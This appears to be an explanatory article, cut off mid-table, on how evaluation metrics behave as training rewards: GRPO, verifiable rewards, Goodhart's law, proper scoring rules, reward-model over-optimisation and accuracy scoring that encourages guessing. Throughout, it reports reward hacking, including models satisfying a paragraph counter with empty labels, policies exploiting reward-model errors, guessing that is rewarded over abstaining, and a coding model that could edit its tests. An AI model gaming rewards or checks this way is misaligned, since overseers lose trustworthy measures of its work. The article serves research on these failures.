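# Evaluation metrics as training rewards: proper scoring rules, verifiable rewards and how optimisation exploits them

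## What changes when a metric becomes a training reward

In machine learning, a metric is a rule that scores a model's output to measure its quality, such as the share of exam questions a language model answers correctly or the share of software tests its code passes. A reward is also a score for an output, but training changes the model to increase it. Developers often use one rule for both purposes. For example, a team that can already mark mathematics answers reliably can use the marks as rewards, which takes little extra work and often succeeds. Sometimes, though, the marks keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, and a rule that measured the model well before training then overstates its quality.

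### From scoring outputs to training on the score

Evaluation measures a model's outputs without changing them. For example, a developer might collect a thousand answers, apply the metric and average the scores. In training, the score also affects which outputs the model produces next. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, meaning a way of choosing outputs. For any prompt, it gives each possible output some probability.

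In reinforcement learning, a language model generates several outputs for the same prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. The reward rule scores each output. An update to the model's weights then makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with the updated model. The model doesn't need correct answers to copy, and the scores are the only guidance it gets apart from the prompts.

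One widely used version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in their experiments. The algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of four contains one answer with reward 1 and three with reward 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the first answer gets +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The update makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four answers had earned the same reward, the group would provide no training signal. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory.

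According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training makes the model's answers more like those "marked as correct" and less like the others. Training therefore reinforces an answer that got a high mark through a marking error just as much as one that deserved it.

Both algorithms usually limit changes to the policy with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the model before this stage of training.

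### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in his writing on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The best-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). The paper, which is about the auditing of British universities, credits the idea to an earlier chapter by Keith Hoskin.

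Many measures remain useful after they become targets, so Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. *Embedded Agency* (2019) follows David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in separating four mechanisms, which differ considerably in how much damage they do. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, needs only an imperfect correlation. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a team that is better than average but less good than its height suggests, and the coach can allow for that. Extremal Goodhart is harder to foresee because optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which the correlation was observed. Causal Goodhart arises when the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which plots how quality first rises and then falls as optimisation continues,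 gives the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the measure, which Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

A metric can correlate strongly with quality and still fail to identify the best outputs. For example, suppose the quality of a model's outputs follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An automatic marker reports quality exactly, except that a bug adds 10 points to one output in a thousand, regardless of its quality. The correlation between mark and quality over all outputs is about 0.95, so the marker would pass any ordinary validation study. But nearly all of the top thousandth of outputs by mark are there because of the bug, and their average quality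 is 0, the same as that of outputs picked at random. The top thousandth by quality would average about 3.4.

The bug does almost no harm when this marker is used for evaluation, because it shifts the average mark by a hundredth of a point, but it is dangerous when the marker supplies the reward. A group of 64 samples contains a bugged output about 6% of the time. GRPO's normalisation then puts that output around six standard deviations above the group average, so it dominates the update. If the bugged outputs share a recognisable feature, the policy will produce more of them in the next round, and the bug will no longer be rare. Training therefore changes the distribution on which the developer measured the correlation.

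El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the general case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They write the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, so M = G + ξ. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law holds only very weakly, and increasing M remains useful. If large discrepancies are more common, in particular if ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of G, then M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worse, "catastrophic" case, where the expected value of the goal falls without limit as the threshold on the measure rises. The outcome depends on the size of the rare errors, which barely affect a correlation computed on ordinary outputs.

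*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking and tests the definition. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy meets. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, a few automated cars drive among human-driven ones. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which agrees well with the true reward in ordinary traffic. Cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2.28 thousand under the base policy to −57.38 thousand. It also fell in the paper's four other environments.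 In one of these, a language model was trained on a learned model of human preferences, and its score from a larger preference model, used as a stand-in for the true reward, dropped from 16.37 to 9.16.

They also proved a bound on how bad things can get. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

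where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) grows as the trained policy spends more of its time in situations that the base policy seldom reached. A high correlation shrinks the subtracted term, and a large departure from ordinary behaviour swells it again. The buggy marker above sits exactly on the bound. For a policy that produces only bugged outputs, the proxy gain and the subtracted term both come to about 9.53, so the guaranteed gain is zero, and zero is also the true gain. With a penalty on this divergence, the same average-speed proxy brought the traffic score to −1.15 thousand, better than the base policy. So a flawed metric can still be a usable reward, provided that the policy stays near the behaviour on which somebody checked the metric.

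*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressure it will guide, and adds that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the target. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, describes a way to check the proxy during training by computing the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent outputs and treating a drift from near 1 towards 0 as a warning. This requires a second, trusted measurement, which is often expensive or missing. Without one, a failing run can appear to be improving. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

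### Scoring rules and honest probabilities

For one kind of output, mathematics can settle in advance what the best-scoring output looks like. That output is a stated probability. A scoring rule is a function that scores a stated probability once the outcome is known. Write q for the stated probability and a for the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and let S(q, a) be a loss, so that lower is better. (To turn a loss into a reward, change its sign.) Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability p. The rule is proper if

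expected S(p, a) ≤ expected S(q, a) for every q,

where the expectation treats the event as happening with probability p. In words, no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, who train models on a Brier score added to a reward for correct answers, list three standard examples, all of them strictly proper:

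- Brier score: S = (a − q)²
- Log score: S = −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)
- Spherical score: S = −(qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)) / √(q² + (1 − q)²)

If an event has a true chance of 0.7 and a forecaster who knows this reports q, the expected Brier loss is 0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q². Reporting 0.5 gives 0.25, reporting 1.0 gives 0.30, and reporting the true 0.7 gives 0.21, the lowest possible value. For any true probability p, the expected loss equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the unavoidable loss from the event's uncertainty, and the second is a penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q = p.

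An obvious alternative, the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, |a − q|, rewards exaggeration. If the event has a 0.7 chance, the expected penalty is 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises. The expected penalty is 0.42 for the honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1.0. The best report is 1 for any event with a chance above one half, and 0 for any event with a chance below one half.

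| Report when the true chance is 0.7 | Brier | Log (natural) | Spherical | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | −0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | −0.76 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | −0.70 | 0.30 |

The absolute difference works as a metric until somebody optimises it. For an event with probability p, an honest forecaster has an expected absolute difference of 2p(1 − p), which is twice the expected Brier loss, so the two rules rank honest forecasters identically. If the probability is 0.7, a policy trained on the Brier score moves towards stating 0.7, while one trained on the absolute difference moves towards 1.0, because samples with higher stated confidence receive more reward on average. In time, the second policy will state certainty about everything it estimates to be more likely than not. This happens without any bug or manipulation, because the rule's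 optimum is at certainty rather than at the true probability.

A proper scoring rule favours honest reports on average. On a single event with a 0.7 chance of happening, a forecaster who reports 1.0 will probably beat one who honestly reports 0.7, because if the event happens, their Brier losses are 0 and 0.09. The honest forecaster does better over many events, because the exaggerator loses a full point each time the event fails to happen. A policy trained on very few events could therefore learn to exaggerate even under a proper rule. A proper rule also gives a forecaster no reason to hide a belief, but the belief itself may still be badly mistaken.

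### Calibration and its blind spot

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right: of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8, about 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups of equal width, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

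ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 with confidence 0.9 and 50 with confidence 0.6. If 40 of the first group and 30 of the second are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05.

A model that is right 60% of the time can get an ECE of zero by attaching the confidence 0.6 to every answer. All its answers then fall into one group, where accuracy equals confidence. But the stated confidence is useless to a reader who wants to know which answers to trust, because right and wrong answers have the same confidence. A second model, also right 60% of the time, might state 0.9 on half of its answers and be right on 90% of them, and state 0.3 on the other half and be right on 30%. Its ECE is also zero, but the Brier score distinguishes the two models,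 averaging 0.24 for the first and 0.15 for the second.

This blind spot is manageable for an evaluator who looks at several metrics together. Damani and colleagues, for example, report ECE alongside accuracy, the Brier score and the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and is 0.5 for any model with constant confidence. ECE would be a poor reward, however, because the policy could get a perfect score by learning its average accuracy and reporting that figure as its confidence in every answer, which is far easier than judging each answer.

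### Verifiable rewards

Everything so far has assumed that somebody can tell whether the event happened or the answer was right. A verifiable reward comes from a check outside the model, such as a comparison with a known answer, a software test or the resolution of a real event. The verifier is the program or model that decides whether an output earns the reward. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts RLVR with the use of human preference models and defines its rewards as automatically checkable, as with unit tests for programs, exact matches for mathematics or a search that confirms a citation.

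The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer and uses its predictions as the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct output and 0 for anything else, and kept the usual KL penalty. Earlier work, which the report acknowledges, had already trained models on answer matching in mathematics. The training set had about 30,000 prompts: 7,473 school-level word problems from GSM8K, 7,500 harder problems from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as the number of paragraphs. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH, and from 81.1 to 82.4 on the instruction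 test.

GRPO is a method for turning scores from any source into updates, while RLVR means using verifiable rewards as the source. The two often appear together, and newcomers tend to confuse them, but each can be used without the other. The DeepSeekMath experiments used GRPO with a learned reward model, and the Tulu team used verifiable rewards with PPO.

A check outside the model leaves no learned judge whose errors the policy can exploit, but it covers only what somebody wrote into it. With a weaker KL penalty, some Tulu models trained on the constraint prompts satisfied the verifier with text that had no meaningful content. Even in a run with a much stronger penalty, a model asked for the length of a pen in five paragraphs replied with only the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5". A program that counts paragraphs does not check whether they contain a length. An exact-match check in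 mathematics has a similar but narrower gap, because it rewards the final answer and ignores the reasoning and any confidence the model states.

Two questions therefore apply to any metric proposed as a reward. The first is which output scores best. For the absolute difference it is a claim of certainty, for ECE it can be a single number repeated on every question, and for a paragraph counter it can be five empty labels. A developer could have worked out each of these on paper before training began. The second question is whether the model can influence the check. A model that forecasts rain cannot affect the weather, but a coding model with permission to edit the test files can change what counts as a pass. A proper scoring rule settles the first question for stated probabilities but offers no protection on the second. A forecaster who can cause an event can state a probability of 1.0, make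 the event happen, and get a perfect Brier score.

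## Learned reward models and the point where more optimisation makes answers worse

Many of the qualities people want from a language model can't be checked against a correct answer. For good summaries or useful advice, the reward usually comes from a reward model, which learns human preferences from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and learned evaluation metrics do much the same job and share many weaknesses, although the researchers who build each seldom cite the other group. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for training that continues past the point where a higher score still means better answers.

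### An experiment with a simulated judge

To find the turning point, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly during optimisation, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoided this expense with a simulation that replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The researchers used the gold model to score 100,000 pairs of answers and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score of the policy's answers, which was not used in the optimisation.

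They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy's weights stay fixed: it writes n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. In reinforcement learning, the weights change. For both, the researchers measured how far the resulting outputs had moved from the starting policy by the KL divergence. For best-of-n this has a simple formula,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

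in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Best-of-2 comes to 0.19 nats, best-of-1,000 to 5.9 and best-of-60,000 to 10.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting policy's gold score to zero, they found that two curves fitted the gold score R well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the growing loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2 (4 nats, or roughly best-of-150). The score would return to its starting value at d = 4 (16 nats) and be negative after that. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the prediction held.

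One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the small proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, its highest score was 0.90, for a description of a tornado full of sharp debris that had a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and with 30,000 samples the top-scoring answer happened to be a decent one about potholes. The smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

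Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also began to fall at a far larger KL divergence. Developers can therefore learn little about how much KL divergence is safe for one method from what is safe for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

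### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much new data improved the proxies, but four passes over the same data did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

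The 2022 experiments left the role of data without a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they proved that

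gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that a given answer is a candidate for the current prompt. The reason for the logarithm is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others, so the most a policy can do is pick the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve grows only as fast as √(2 log N).

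In the experiments, the highest gold score that best-of-n reached (with n up to 8,192) closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M itself explained 99.0%, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical ceiling by only about 37%. By the same formula, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of distance. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels. However, the experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train a policy or use human preferences.

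Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a given distance d into k such rounds should add β × d × log k to the gold score, if α and β stay the same across rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a small policy and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but for most methods the gains flattened after three, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best by a wide margin. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was the most robust choice, because policies that continued from over-optimised weights often failed to recover.

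More optimisation can also make answers worse when there is no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and related methods degrade in a similar way as the KL divergence grows.

### Why the curve turns

An imperfect proxy does not by itself explain the downturn, because selecting answers by such a proxy can still improve quality. Suppose that an answer's proxy score is its quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24, so the highest proxy score among 1,000 answers averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance,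 so on average each accounts for half of that score. The chosen answer therefore has an average quality of about 2.3, compared with 0 for all answers.

The proxy score is twice the answer's true quality, and picking by true quality would have given 3.2. But 2.3 is a large improvement on the average answer, and a larger n would raise it further. Gao and colleagues proved more generally that, with independent, normally distributed error, expected quality is a fixed fraction of the proxy score and always rises with it. This mild effect, called regressional Goodhart, can explain a gold score that rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not one that falls.

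The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Formally, the chance that the error exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. For example, the error could follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to keep its standard deviation at 1, with quality distributed as before. The correlation between proxy and quality over all answers is still 0.71.

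| Answers sampled | Quality of the pick, normal error | Quality of the pick, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

With 10 samples, the heavy-tailed proxy does slightly better because most of its errors are small. With a million, its top-scoring answer has an average proxy score of about 81, nearly all of it error, and is close in quality to a randomly chosen answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

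Error that is independent of quality can bring quality back to where it started, but no lower, however heavy the error's tail. Quality falls below that level only if large errors tend to occur on bad answers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses such a case, in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where quality is lowest. As the threshold on the proxy rises, expected quality falls towards its minimum. In this example it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of the pattern under independence. The paper also finds that quality keeps rising, even if it is correlated with error, when both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error.

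Optimisation can do harm even when the proxy's errors are light-tailed, if those errors depend on the quality of the answer. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on answers of middling quality. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the very highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers, because a middling answer with a large error is more common than an answer good enough to deserve the same score.

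This kind of dependence is the most likely explanation for the 2022 curves. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked approximately normal on text from a chat model, which suggests light-tailed errors. With light tails and independence, over-optimisation should not occur, so they infer that independence fails. They leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. A learned preference for length, the earlier example from Gao and colleagues, would produce the dependence. Optimisation would lead to answers far longer than any in the comparisons, and those answers would score too high because they are too long.

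### Penalties on distance from the starting model

The usual protection is the KL penalty, but Kwa and colleagues proved that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, no KL penalty, however strong, guarantees that a higher score means better answers. For any target score and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget, and its answers may be no better than the starting model's.

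The heavy-tailed error from the table, for example, exceeds 1,000 in about two answers out of ten billion. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has an average proxy score at least 10 points higher, yet its KL divergence is only 0.17 nats, less than for best-of-2. A policy that instead produces errors above a million, once in 100,000 answers, also gains at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare the answers originally were, and with a heavy tail this logarithm grows much more slowly than the score. If the error were normally distributed, the first policy's KL divergence would be about 5,000 nats.

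The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. A run that samples 64 answers per prompt would almost never produce an error with a probability of two in ten billion unless earlier updates had already made it more likely. Kwa and colleagues searched deliberately for token sequences with a high reward. If a policy produced the best one they found 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, while its KL divergence would rise by over 13 nats. They could not search every sequence, and they warn that future reward sources may have heavier tails.

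Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created the heavy-tailed case on purpose. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters by GRPO and raised the proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This preserves the order of the answers but stretches the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model, used as a stand-in for true quality, rose and then collapsed. It stayed far more stable when they replaced KL with a Rényi divergence of order 2 or higher, which charges much more for making a rare answer common. (Order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used.)

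However, they kept the same penalty coefficient throughout. Because Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, the higher orders were also stricter penalties, and some of the stability may come from the policy having moved less. Their theorem limits how far the proxy score can inflate within a given budget, but it does not guarantee that quality improves.

A bounded reward also rules out the catastrophic case, because no single answer can earn an enormous score. Pass-or-fail rewards are already bounded. Clipping an unbounded reward has a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

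In the 2022 experiments with ordinary reward models, the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, as stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that would be safe to optimise without limit. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

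Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy and true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

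That second proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time, for an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 1.5. The first policy scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and two such sums that never disagree anywhere in a solid region must produce the same ranking. The result still holds if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. For a finite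 list of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, but the proof constructs it from the true reward, which a developer seldom has.

The theorem assumes a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Text generation fits this description if the state is the whole text so far and the length has a limit. Language models also randomise, so the theorem applies to the set of all conceivable text-producing policies. But a real network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so the policies it can reach may not fill a solid region. The definition is also strict, because a proxy counts as hackable even if the only reversals involve policies that training would never visit. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

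### The geometry of the turn, and a rule for stopping

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training on a proxy reward often improves the true reward first and reduces it later. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, moving from an interior point straight along the proxy's direction improves both rewards. Eventually the path hits a face and has to turn along it, and moving in the new direction may reduce the true reward.

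The smallest example has one prompt and three possible answers, A, B and C. Their true rewards are 1, 0.2 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 0.9, 1 and 0. The proxy correctly ranks C last but wrongly ranks B above A. A policy that starts with a probability of one third on each answer has a true reward of 0.40. The steepest way to raise the proxy reward is to move probability from C to both A and B. When C's probability reaches zero, A has a probability of 0.47, B has 0.53, and the true reward is 0.58. The only remaining way to raise the proxy reward is to move probability from A to B, which eventually lowers the true reward to 0.20. The proxy reward rises throughout, from 0.63 to 0.95 and then to 1.

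The proxy also rises much more slowly on the second leg, by 0.07 per unit of distance compared with 0.78 on the first. The stopping rule uses this slowdown. Suppose that the developer knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. The rule is to stop as soon as

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction,

where the length is that of the part of the direction along which policies can actually move. In the example this length is 0.78 and the true angle is about 54 degrees, so the threshold is 0.63. The first leg clears it and the second does not, and training stops exactly at the peak. As long as θ really is an upper limit, the rule guarantees that the true reward never falls during training.

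Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every drop, but it often stopped optimisation while the true reward was still rising, because it guards against every possible true reward within the angle θ. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The guarantee does not hold if the assumed angle is too small.

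Both quantities in the rule are hard to obtain for a language model. The coordinates would have to cover every possible text, so a developer could only estimate them from samples, which Karwowski and colleagues expect to take a lot of computation and give noisy results. The angle is also unknown unless someone can measure the true reward on some outputs, for example with expert judgements. A developer with such judgements can also use them to score saved versions of the policy directly and keep the best one, as long as the judgements have not become part of the reward.

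## Accuracy scoring and the incentive to guess

When questions have known answers, developers can mark outputs against an answer key instead of using a reward model. The usual metric, accuracy, gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so an abstention such as "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so answering is better whenever p is above zero.

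Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first model abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right. The second model ranks higher, with 64% accuracy against 60%, although it gave 36 false answers and the first gave none.

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements produced by a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that they persist because most tests reward guessing. (A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.) They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under accuracy scoring it has a higher expected score than abstaining. They also prove that, whatever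 probabilities a model assigns to possible answer keys, some answer has a higher expected score than "I don't know", because at least one answer must have a chance of earning the point and abstaining has none.

Kalai and colleagues then reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to score replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" may score below an answer with invented facts. Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but a model that answered every question wrongly with zero confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

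### A penalty tied to a confidence threshold

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Since 1 − t is positive, answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, and one with a 70% chance expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. (The 2025 preprint lists the penalty at this threshold as 2, but that is a slip: a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

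| Threshold t | Penalty for a mistake | Expected score at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

With t at 0.75, the cautious model from the earlier example still scores 60, but the guessing model's score falls to 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore. They also want the prompt to include the threshold, so that one model can adapt to any value of t. They call this ability behavioural calibration, and an evaluator can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

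### Right-or-wrong marks as a reward

Using the same scoring as a training reward favours guessing even when nearly all guesses are wrong. Suppose a policy samples 64 answers to a hard question, abstaining in 32 and guessing in 32, and only one guess is right. Under GRPO's normalisation, the right guess gets an advantage of +7.9, and every other sample, whether a wrong guess or an abstention, gets −0.13. The advantages sum to +4.0 for the guesses and −4.0 for the abstentions, so the update shifts probability from abstaining to guessing.

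Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured how such training affects confidence, which they defined as the probability that the model gave to the answer option it chose. They trained each of three sizes of the open model Qwen3 in two ways on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to output the correct option directly. In RLVR, it reasoned first and received a reward of 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise.

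| CommonsenseQA results (%) | Accuracy, 1.7 billion parameters | ECE | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 67.5 | 29.9 | 80.5 | 16.8 |
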